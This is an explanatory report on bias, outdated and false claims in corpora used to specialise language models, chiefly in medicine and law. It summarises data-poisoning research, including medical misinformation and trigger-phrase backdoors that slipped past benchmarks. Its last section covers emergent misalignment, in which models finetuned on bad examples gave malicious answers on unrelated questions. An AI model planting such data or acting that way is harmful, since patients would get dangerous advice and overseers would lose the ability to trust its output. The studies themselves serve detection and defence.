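# Bias and false claims in the text used to specialise language models: detection, correction and disclosure

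## How skew and false claims enter a domain-specific corpus

A domain-specific corpus is a body of text from one field, such as medicine, law or finance, that developers use to specialise a language model. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the text it receives. Because training rewards only this fit, a false sentence that appears often can shape the predictions more than a true one that appears once, and a group of patients the text seldom mentions will have little influence on them. People who rely on the model are therefore affected by how well the corpus represents those the model will serve and by how many of its statements are untrue.

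### From a general model to a specialised one

Most medical models begin as general ones, already trained on a broad mass of web pages, books and articles. Developers once disagreed about whether to start from a general model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) recounts that the makers of BioBERT (2020) continued training a general model called BERT, while the makers of PubMedBERT (2021) trained from scratch on biomedical text, arguing that a general model's vocabulary fits medical terms badly. Continuing to train an existing model takes much less computation than starting from scratch.

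Continued pretraining trains the model on plain documents from the new field in the same way as the original pretraining. The model receives a passage from a cardiology article, for example, and predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters according to how far off it was. Nobody marks which sentences are important or correct. The material varies widely. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical models, describes one system whose developers mixed biomedical literature with real clinical data, and another, EHR-R1, whose developers used 3.5 million patient records.

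Supervised finetuning uses pairs of requests and model answers. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, includes a sample pair that asks whether metoprolol is a beta-blocker or an antiplatelet drug and gives the answer "Beta-blocker". The tutorial calls this stage instruction finetuning and uses "supervised fine-tuning" for what most writers call continued pretraining. Continued pretraining and supervised finetuning both reduce the sum of −log p(token | everything before it), which grows large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In continued pretraining the sum runs over the whole document, and in supervised finetuning it usually runs over the answer alone. A corpus for continued pretraining can hold billions of tokens, whereas Nazar and colleagues put the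 usual minimum for a finetuning set at a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples, so experts can read a fair share of the finetuning set but almost none of the pretraining corpus. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers.

What a model learns from a corpus depends partly on the model's size, and larger models retain far more than small ones. *MedLLM* (2026) reports on a model of about 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Continued pretraining halved its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on medical writing. Yet it answered only 27.9% of questions correctly on a four-option medical exam, where guessing yields 25%. The model had learned how medical prose reads but not the facts, so false statements in the corpus might have affected it as little as true ones.

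### Representation bias, association bias and false claims

Representation bias means that a group, region, language or kind of case appears in the text more or less often than in the population the model will serve. A corpus of English medical articles has this bias for a hospital in Leipzig, but may suit one in Leeds quite well. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) used a German medical dataset, FineMed-de, to adapt general models from the Qwen and Mistral families.

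Association bias means that the text links a group with a trait or disease more or less strongly than the facts warrant. For example, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) cites studies documenting that Black patients receive inadequate pain relief. Records of that care would link being Black with needing fewer painkillers, and a model trained on them could learn the link even if every record were accurate. Other cases are harder to judge. The same team ran a sentiment classifier over Wikipedia sentences about notable Americans, and it rated 12.6% of those about Hispanic and Latino people as negative, the highest share for any ethnic group in the sample. That figure alone cannot show whether the text is biased, because the negative sentences may accurately describe what happened in those people's lives.

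A false claim is an untrue statement in the training text. It may be a mistake, outdated, retracted or deliberately false. For example, the French version of EU Directive 2002/15/EC, as first published, required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, which was later corrected to two. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found the one-year version still in a public dataset for training legal models.

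### Building HC4

The Healthcare Comprehensive Commons Corpus (HC4) shows how skew and false claims can enter a corpus even when nobody is careless. Maslenkova and colleagues at M42, an Abu Dhabi company, built HC4 from 89 billion tokens of healthcare text and published an unusually full account of how they did it. They also used the corpus to test small models for biased prescribing.

They began with three large collections. They took a complete copy, dated 24 January 2024, of the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus (S2ORC), a database of scientific papers. They took abstracts from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical literature. They also used about two terabytes of descriptions, without article text, from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, to select and download relevant papers. They then added open-access journals, two preprint servers, medical wikis, a few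 open books and clinical guidelines.

The team then kept only documents in English, which it identified using catalogue data and language-detection software. It also required a licence that allows commercial use, which excluded documents under the common "non-commercial" licences. It counted anything with a PubMed identifier as biomedical. S2ORC papers without one had to fall into a listed category, but the list included physics, engineering and sociology as well as medicine. The team removed records under 500 characters.

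The cleaning step converted PDFs to plain text with GROBID, removed web addresses and references, and deleted an abstract wherever the full article was present. Removing references makes the text read more smoothly, but it also separates each claim from the evidence cited for it.

The last step removed near-duplicates. The team treated each document as the set of all its runs of five consecutive words. The overlap between two documents A and B is their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. Comparing 36 million documents pair by pair would take too long, so the team used MinHash. A hash function assigns each run a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of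 matches across 256 such functions gives a good estimate of it. The program compared only documents with similar results, and treated two documents as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.85.

Deduplication removed 1.85% of the documents. It catches copied text but not claims repeated in different words, so two papers that give the same wrong dose in different wording both stay. When two versions of a text differ only in a corrected figure, the similarity score doesn't show which one is current.

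| Source | Documents | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full text found through OpenAlex | 5,231,457 | 38.80 | 43.6% |
| S2ORC full text with a PubMed or PubMed Central identifier | 3,522,678 | 27.50 | 30.9% |
| S2ORC full text without one | 1,175,283 | 8.34 | 9.4% |
| Abstracts | 24,699,369 | 7.45 | 8.4% |
| PLOS, Frontiers, Nature and eLife journals | 725,001 | 4.91 | 5.5% |
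| Preprints (bioRxiv, medRxiv) | 252,273 | 1.87 | 2.1% |
| IntechOpen and open books | 14,985 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| Medical wikis | 53,821 | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| Clinical guidelines | 9,377 | 0.03 | 0.03% |

HC4 consists overwhelmingly of research papers. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of its tokens, while preprints, which need not have passed peer review, make up roughly sixty times as much. Its sources include no patient records or conversations with patients. A model trained on HC4 is therefore exposed to diseases in proportion to how much scientists write about them, which is a poor guide to how often family doctors see them.

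The licence rule probably skews the corpus as well, since it selects papers by the publishing terms of their journals and funders, which are not necessarily related to medical importance. The extent of this skew is hard to tell because the published table includes only documents that passed the language and licence filters, and it groups them by source rather than by the country, age or sex of the patients they describe. The licences also forbid the team to redistribute part of the corpus, so outsiders can inspect only a subset.

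Writing about finance is similarly uneven in which firms it covers. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked several language models for the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies, using 197,011 questions covering 1980 to 2022. Llama-3-70B-Chat's odds of answering correctly were about 2.7 times as high for a company with ten times the market value. Regulatory filings for all these firms have been public since 1995, so access alone cannot explain the gap in later years. A likelier cause is that journalists, analysts and investors write more about big companies, though Shah and colleagues did not examine the training text. The same model was also somewhat more likely to give a wrong figure for a large firm than for a small one, for which it more often gave no figure.

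### How false claims get in

Some errors enter a corpus by accident. In 2025 readers noticed the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s whose scans had merged words from neighbouring columns. It reappeared decades later in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the team gave OpenAI's GPT-3 snippets of the original articles, it consistently completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 did not. They thought the most likely source was Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages. HC4 also depends on software that extracts text from PDFs, so similar errors can occur there.

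Legal datasets can contain errors from the official texts themselves. The EU corrects an act by publishing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia checked 2,082 corrected passages in EurlexResources, a dataset of EU acts, and found 1,989 of them (95.5%) still in their erroneous form. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying in this study, so the count of 46 deserves some caution. A legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources preferred the erroneous wording no more often than the general model it came from, so an error's presence in a dataset is weaker evidence of an effect on the model than it may seem.

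Medical advice also goes out of date while the old text stays in circulation. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, studied the reviews of evidence published by Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of them as new trials appear. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they saw a possible small benefit to weigh against the growth of resistant bacteria. Vladika and colleagues then counted mentions of each review in Dolma, an open training corpus, and found that older reviews appear more often because they have had longer to spread across the web. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outdated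 rule for staging a tumour can change the whole treatment plan.

Older text does not always dominate a model's answers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate when asked what guidelines had recommended in a given past year as when asked about current guidelines. The two findings are compatible, since a model may repeat an old recommendation without being able to date it correctly.

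Retracted papers can bring false claims into a corpus. Journals usually issue a notice when they retract an article, but copies made earlier do not change. Gracia looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a corpus drawn from the same Semantic Scholar database as two-fifths of HC4, and estimated that it contained about 12,229 of them. For 79% of those, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The study did not cover HC4, but Maslenkova and colleagues describe no check for retractions and no filter by date, although they collected publication years. Not all of these papers are false. Retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases and fabricated or falsified data in 7%, while others concerned plagiarism or duplicate publication, which can leave the findings sound. Developers also cannot rely on a model to identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large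 Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and each wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted in more than 80% of cases.

Social media posts and blogs seldom enter a curated corpus like HC4. They reach the model earlier, through the web text developers used for its general training. Vladika and colleagues cite research showing that online accounts often misrepresent scientific findings. Careful selection at the specialising stage does not remove what the model has already learned.

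Machine-assisted text now reaches even curated sources. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) measured how often words that chatbots favour appear in almost 1.2 million PubMed Central papers and compared this with the trend before ChatGPT. It estimates that 19% of papers in 2023, and 89% in December 2025, had some machine help. HC4's main sources date from January 2024 and so largely predate the change; a team repeating the work today would collect a very different literature. Much of this help is translation or polishing, and it does not make a paper false. It is also much more common among authors outside mainly English-speaking countries (72% against 37% in 2025), so excluding machine-assisted papers would introduce a new representation bias.

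The growth of formulaic papers is more worrying. Suchak, Spick and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for studies that used a large US health survey to link one factor to one disease. They found about four a year until 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Many of these studies did not allow for the false positives that arise when researchers search for associations in this way, and most will never be retracted.

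Developers can use a language model to write finetuning data. Nazar and colleagues describe a dataset for which GPT-4 expanded 167 expert-written examples into more than 52,000. A model trained on such examples can pick up any error or prejudice in the model that wrote them. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) add in *Tracing the Data Trail* that this practice creates a second layer of unknown sources, because developers of the leading models rarely disclose what those models were trained on.

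Finally, people can plant text on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning when the aim is to change what a model says or does. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, one of the preprints stated that the whole paper was made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real. Some chatbots search the web as they answer, so this does not prove that the claim was in any model's training data. But some scientists cited the preprints in their own papers, through which the claim could reach even a corpus that excludes preprints.

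## Four views on what to do about flawed training text

Errors and skew enter a corpus at more points than any team can guard, and people who work on the problem disagree about where to put the effort. Some would clean the text before training. Others would correct the trained model and check its answers. Still others would describe the corpus openly and test the model on the people it will serve. Some developers also say they should not have to publish details of their data. Several of the people quoted below hold more than one of these views.

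### Clean the corpus first

The most direct remedy for false sentences in a corpus is to remove them before a model learns from them. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who studies medical language models, told NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that reliance on unverified data "makes them vulnerable to low-quality, and sometimes inaccurate, information". He is the senior author of the study that advocates of cleaning cite most readily, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced one token in every 100,000 of The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as models trained on the unaltered text on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use.

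The benchmark result matters as much as the damage, because a benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a model can pass it while giving dangerous advice on something it leaves out. A developer who relied on the scores would release such a model in good faith. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government patient-safety site's summary of the study, concludes that models "must be trained on accurate information" for their output to be safe.

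Some evidence also suggests that later training leaves early flaws in place. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked one measure of bias through the stages of training. It rose from 17.8% in the pretrained model to 35.8% after supervised finetuning, 46.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. The part classed as "deep" began at 9.8 percentage points and stayed close to that level throughout. The increase came after pretraining, however, so a developer who cleaned only the pretraining text would have missed it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites similar evidence from a 2023 experiment, in which models whose pretraining took account of human preferences wrote less toxic text than models finetuned afterwards, though these models had only about 100 million parameters.

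Developers can choose cleaner sources instead of sifting through everything. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first corpus that leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl and consists mostly of text that editors or moderators had already checked. Its builders hope that this will reduce bias and offensive content.

Elon Musk has proposed something far more ambitious. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports a post of 20 June 2025 in which Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, he planned to have Grok, the model made by his company xAI, rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, fill its gaps and delete its errors, and then to retrain Grok on the result. He also asked users of X to supply "divisive facts" for the training. But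 Grok learned from the same uncorrected text, and somebody has to decide what counts as an error. A misprinted EU directive can be checked against an official version, which usually doesn't exist for a divisive fact.

### Correct the model and check its answers

People who would rather work on the finished model argue that there is too much text to check. A reader who gave one minute to each document in HC4 would need about 300 working years, and one minute is not enough to check a dose against the evidence. The work would also never be finished, since medical verdicts keep changing, as Cochrane's reviews show. They would instead question the model directly about the drugs a hospital uses, and question it again after each correction.

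Alber and colleagues, whose experiment supports cleaning, also built a tool for this approach. It compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The tool caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of that share and the share of its alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five alarms was false. The tool works the same way whether an error came from the corpus or originated in the model. Someone must still keep the graph accurate, but a graph is much smaller than a corpus.

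A bolder argument holds that removing bad text can make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, begin with how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept disturbs others. The team measures this overlap, or entanglement, for concept *i* as

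E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept stands at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 that it shares a line with one of them. In a toy network with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, rare patterns were the most entangled. As the team added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

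Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus, constant and added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Without further intervention, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing. The team then steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 internal components away from the toxic direction during writing. Under steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, although the benefit reversed when the share grew too large. It isn't clear that this carries over to medicine, because a wrong dose reads just like a right one and lacks the recognisable style of abuse. A model may also have no single direction for "false" that a developer could steer away from.

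*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers a more practical objection to cleaning. It compares models trained with and without filtering out text about AI, in both cases after adding documents that show AI behaving well. The difference between the two groups largely disappeared after later training, and the paper concludes that the gain from filtering is too small to justify the complexity and the risk of losing useful text. However, adding the documents also changed the training data, and the study concerns how AI systems behave rather than whether medical claims are true.

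Sometimes a model needs to be trained on material that a filter would remove. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) gives the example of a therapy chatbot, which must be able to discuss sex, drug use and suicide. Finetuning can teach it to do so appropriately. For an earlier Google model, LaMDA, some crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers and others labelled them, and developers used the labels to train the model to screen its own output. But this method finds only the failures that people think to provoke. A clinical version would also need mental health professionals instead of crowdworkers, which would cost much more.

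### Describe the corpus and test the model where it will be used

A third group doubts that a neutral corpus can exist. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, write that language data "will always include pre-existing biases", because the people who produced it have them. One of their examples is a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. In its training text, the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words.

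Bender and Friedman use the term "emergent bias" for bias that arises when people use a system on a population it was not built for. Work on the corpus cannot rule it out, because it depends on where people use the system. Bender and Friedman therefore ask developers to publish a data statement, a short account of whose language a dataset contains and why the developers chose it, so that users can judge whether the dataset suits their purpose.

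Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, made a similar proposal, modelled on electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet stating its operating limits. They also draw a parallel with drug trials, which for years enrolled too narrow a range of people and produced drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for patients of other ages, sexes or races. They want people rather than software to write the datasheets, because answering the questions may lead a dataset's makers to change it. Datasheets have since become a standard recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to add a training dataset to their registers only if it has one.

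On this view, cleaning is another choice that needs to be described. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that filters for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of dialect, that filters built around English can shift the mix of topics, and that removing duplicates can change how often a fact appears. C4, which Li and colleagues used as their clean text, was filtered with a public list of obscene words that includes "twink", a slang term for a young gay man. As Keeling points out, such a filter may remove the websites where gay people write about their own lives, and a health chatbot trained on the remaining text would understand them less well.

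Keeling's main argument concerns the usual advice on bias, which is to make the training data representative. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its British and Canadian counterparts told developers of medical devices that their datasets should represent the intended patients. Keeling, who works at Google Research, thinks this advice suits models built for a single task. Suppose a model predicts strokes from a blood-sugar measure. The link is stronger in women over 55 than in younger women, so a model trained on data from few older women will be less accurate for them. This bias is a measurable gap in accuracy caused by missing data, and adding older women's records should narrow it.

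Neither part of that diagnosis is reliable for general-purpose language models. Some biases are not gaps in accuracy, so comparing accuracy between groups would not reveal them. For example, a chatbot may tell a patient that a drug to prevent HIV is likely to cause a "mild" loss of kidney function. The word "mild" suggests that the risk is acceptable, which is for the patient to decide. Other biases come from general text that the medical team never chose. BERT represented the United States as quite distinct from other countries but grouped the countries of the Global South together, apparently because its training text contained less about each of them. Keeling calls this "semantic haze" and suggests that it could worsen advice to, say, a teenager whose boyfriend's family wants an Islamic marriage.

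Representative data may not remove a bias, even when that bias is a gap in accuracy. Keeling imagines a hospital that finetunes BERT on psychiatric notes to predict which patients will become violent. Words such as "resist" and "non-compliant" may well help the prediction. But one study found that US clinicians use such words more often about Black patients, and Keeling supposes that they do so even when the patients behave no differently. The model would then overestimate the danger from Black patients, and a given risk score would correspond to less violence among them than among others. (Keeling's text reverses this last comparison, apparently by mistake.) The problem would remain even if the notes contained exactly the right proportion of Black patients, so correcting what this report calls representation bias would not correct association bias.

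Keeling did not train the model in this thought experiment, and the systems discussed date from 2023 or earlier. Keeling does not reject the advice to use representative data, which remains useful for the finetuning set. But the argument also weakens the case for relying on description alone. A datasheet that gave the ethnic make-up of those psychiatric notes would have looked reassuring. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets do not prove what a dataset contains, and Bender and Friedman accept that nobody may know who wrote web text. Finding bias therefore depends heavily on testing the model with the kinds of patients and notes it will be used on.

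### Keep the details confidential

The fullest case for secrecy comes from xAI's lawsuit against California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company starts from a premise that Oermann would accept, that a model is only as good as its training data. Developers therefore spend heavily on finding good sources that their rivals have overlooked.

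The motion's best example is a model specialised in law. Any developer can download judgments from court websites, but one that also finds less obvious sources, or assembles a set of briefs on common legal questions, may build a better model. Many of the documents may be public, but the value lies in knowing which ones to combine, and xAI cites a court ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. It argues that the size of a dataset and the methods used to clean it also deserve protection, because disclosing them would show competitors what they lack. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that, in its complaint, xAI predicts that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

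This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for flawed text, because paying doctors or lawyers to check a corpus is expensive, and a company will be less willing to do it if a rival can copy the recipe.

xAI also denies that disclosure would help the public. Its complaint asks how a consumer could tell whether a navigation model trained on a thousand road maps is better than one trained on ten thousand. People can judge how well a product works, the company argues, and it already publishes test results, including how its models respond to pressure to give wrong answers.

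Supporters of the law reply that people can use the information. Jacqui Irwin, the California legislator behind the bill, said that consumers could "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the free-speech organisation's brief in the case, argues that transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, an advocacy group for AI regulation, says that removing certain text is probably the best protection against models that help people make weapons, but that "without data transparency we cannot tell if this has been done". Outsiders would also need that transparency to check a developer's claim that it has removed retracted papers.

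xAI's own premise causes it some trouble here. If data largely determines how good a model is, a description of the data must tell a competent reader something about the model. Most consumers are not competent readers in this sense, but a hospital choosing between two medical models can hire one. On the other hand, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries, and that these are quite general. That makes it harder for xAI to show that complying would give away secrets, but it also makes it less likely that the summaries tell a hospital what it needs to know.

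### Combining the views

Most of these positions are compatible. Maslenkova and colleagues curated and described HC4, and also trained three kinds of model on it and on two general web corpora to compare how readily the models would prescribe opioids to different groups of patients. Alber and colleagues warn about the corpus, screen the answers and support calls for better records of where data comes from. Musk wants to clean the data while his company fights to keep its details private, which is also consistent.

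Secrecy conflicts directly only with open description. A law can reduce this conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets, as another California law, SB 53, does. However, the redacted part may be what a hospital most wants to see. Cleaning and later correction compete mainly for money and expert time, since a cardiologist can't spend the same hour reading the corpus and testing the model. They contradict each other only if Li and colleagues' result extends to false claims, because developers would then have a reason to leave some in the corpus.

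The remaining disagreements are largely about facts, such as how much bad text it takes to change a model. If a tiny share is enough, careless collection is dangerous, but even careful cleaning may leave too much behind. It is therefore important to know whether anyone can find false, outdated or skewed text among millions of documents at a reasonable cost and without discarding sound material.

Even if developers find the flawed text, removing or rebalancing it may not change what the model does, because the behaviour may come from general training that they did not change. If the model has already learned a false claim, developers need a correction that still holds when a user rephrases the question and doesn't damage what the model knows about related subjects. The case for working on the finished model depends on whether changing the text works and whether such a correction is possible.

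The dispute over secrecy also raises the question of whether the documents developers publish let a doctor, a buyer or an independent researcher learn anything about a model that they could not learn by testing it.

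## How much false text it takes to change a model

A developer who wants to clean a corpus needs to know how much error a model can tolerate. Researchers usually study this by training the same model twice, once on text that contains false claims and once on a matched control, in which the same passages are true or neutral. Any consistent difference between the two models comes from the false claims. Estimates of how much false text causes harm range from one token in 100,000 to more than half of the training examples. They differ mainly because researchers trained their models in different ways, measured the amount of false text differently and tested the finished models on different tasks.

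### One token in 100,000

The lowest estimate for medical falsehoods is 0.001% of training tokens. Alber and colleagues replaced part of The Pile with false medical text, and this was the smallest share at which they detected a significant rise in harmful answers. The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the false text came to about a million tokens. This model and its control completed short, ordinary openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "risks" or "treatment". Clinicians who did not know which model had written a passage judged whether it could harm a patient.

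The team reported a 4.8% rise in harmful completions, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) repeats that figure. The news site TechSpot reported that "over 7 percent" of the altered model's answers contained incorrect information. The 4.8% is an increase over the control, whereas TechSpot's figure is a total. If the increase is in percentage points, both figures are consistent with a control that gave harmful answers 2% or 3% of the time.

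The benchmarks that failed to reveal the damage included MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian entrance exams. Models trained on higher proportions of false text (0.5% or 1%) also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false text had not covered, according to TechSpot.

In the 89 billion tokens of HC4, a dose of 0.001% would be 890,000 tokens, or about 1,800 passages of 500 tokens each, among some 36 million documents. A reader who sampled 1,000 documents at random would probably find none of these passages. This calculation shows the scale of the problem but doesn't predict how the false text would affect a model trained on HC4. The Pile is a general collection, whereas nearly everything in HC4 concerns health, so the same share of false text would be mixed with far more true text on the same subjects.

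Alber's models were also small and had only been pretrained. Companies train their chatbots further on how to respond, which might suppress some of the harmful completions.

### Share and count

The amount of false text in a corpus can be measured as a share of the whole or as a number of passages. If a corpus contains 1,800 false passages and its owners double its size with sound text, the share halves but the number stays the same. Developers can reduce the harm by adding sound text if the harm depends on the share, but otherwise they have to find the false passages.

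In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They planted documents linking a particular phrase to meaningless output. Roughly the same small number of these documents made models of every size respond to the phrase with meaningless output, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This behaviour therefore depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text.

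The result may not extend to false claims. Ordinary text contains almost nothing that contradicts a link between a rare phrase and gibberish, but it contains many true statements that contradict a false one about a common drug, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. The researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports an experiment in which true and false statements competed. Tian and Rizoiu continued training two small Qwen models on a corpus that gave the true capital of each target country 465 times. They added either 500 or 1,000 sentences per country naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the controls, the added sentences named the true capital. With 500 false sentences, 52% of the statements about each capital were false, and the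 models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, the false share rose to 68%, and the models preferred the false capital every time.

The larger dose also shows that false text can be a large share of the training text but amount to relatively few tokens. False sentences made up about 35% of all the training text, 35,000 times Alber's smallest harmful share, but they came to at most 220,000 tokens, less than a quarter of Alber's million. The models went through these tokens three times.

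Neither number applies directly to other training runs. In a separate test, Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 128 false sentences per capital, and it preferred the false capital for all 12 countries. That corpus contained no true statements about those countries to offset the false ones. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, was also at least four times as high as in the Qwen runs.

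This suggests that false text is most dangerous on subjects that few people write about. A thousand false passages about aspirin would be a small minority of the passages on aspirin in a medical corpus, but the same number could outnumber all the other passages on a rare disease. An invented disease such as bixonimania is the extreme case, because the people who invented it produced every early document about it.

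### Wrong answers in a finetuning set

Developers who finetune a model on a few thousand examples usually think of false text as a share of the dataset. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on sets of 6,000 questions and answers about coding, finance, health or law. In each set, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were wrong. They tested obvious and subtle errors separately, except in coding, where they used only obvious ones. An AI judge then rated each model's answers to new questions in its field.

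The paper contradicts itself about the result. In the abstract, the team writes that 10–25% incorrect data is enough to "dramatically degrade domain performance". In the results section, the same amounts have "insignificant effects on both technical performance and moral alignment". The published counts of ratings settle the matter. They give the following percentages of answers rated poor or dangerous:

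| Wrong training examples | Code | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Health, obvious errors | Health, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
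| GPT-4o without finetuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When up to a quarter of the training examples were wrong, the finetuned models gave hardly more bad answers than the original GPT-4o. When half were wrong, up to a tenth of the answers were bad, and that share rose quickly as the proportion of wrong examples increased further.

These figures may not contradict Alber's, because the test was too coarse to detect a rise as small as 4.8%. Each percentage is based on about 100 answers, or about 50 for subtle errors in finance and health. A model that gives no bad answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, or 6% if it was asked only 50, and either rate would matter to a hospital. The low figures for subtle errors deserve particular caution, because an AI judge may miss the same errors that a careless reader would. One model finetuned mostly on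 subtle legal errors produced the claim that US patents still go to the first person to invent, although the US now uses a first-to-file system.

The models also differed in their prior training. Alber's models learned medicine from the altered corpus itself, whereas GPT-4o had learned a great deal of medicine and law before Ouyang and colleagues finetuned it. A minority of wrong examples on scattered topics may do little to displace what it had learned.

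### From wrong advice to wider misbehaviour

Finetuning a model on wrong answers or other bad examples from one narrow subject can also make it behave harmfully on many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They compiled 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They finetuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 questions from outside the training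 data, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

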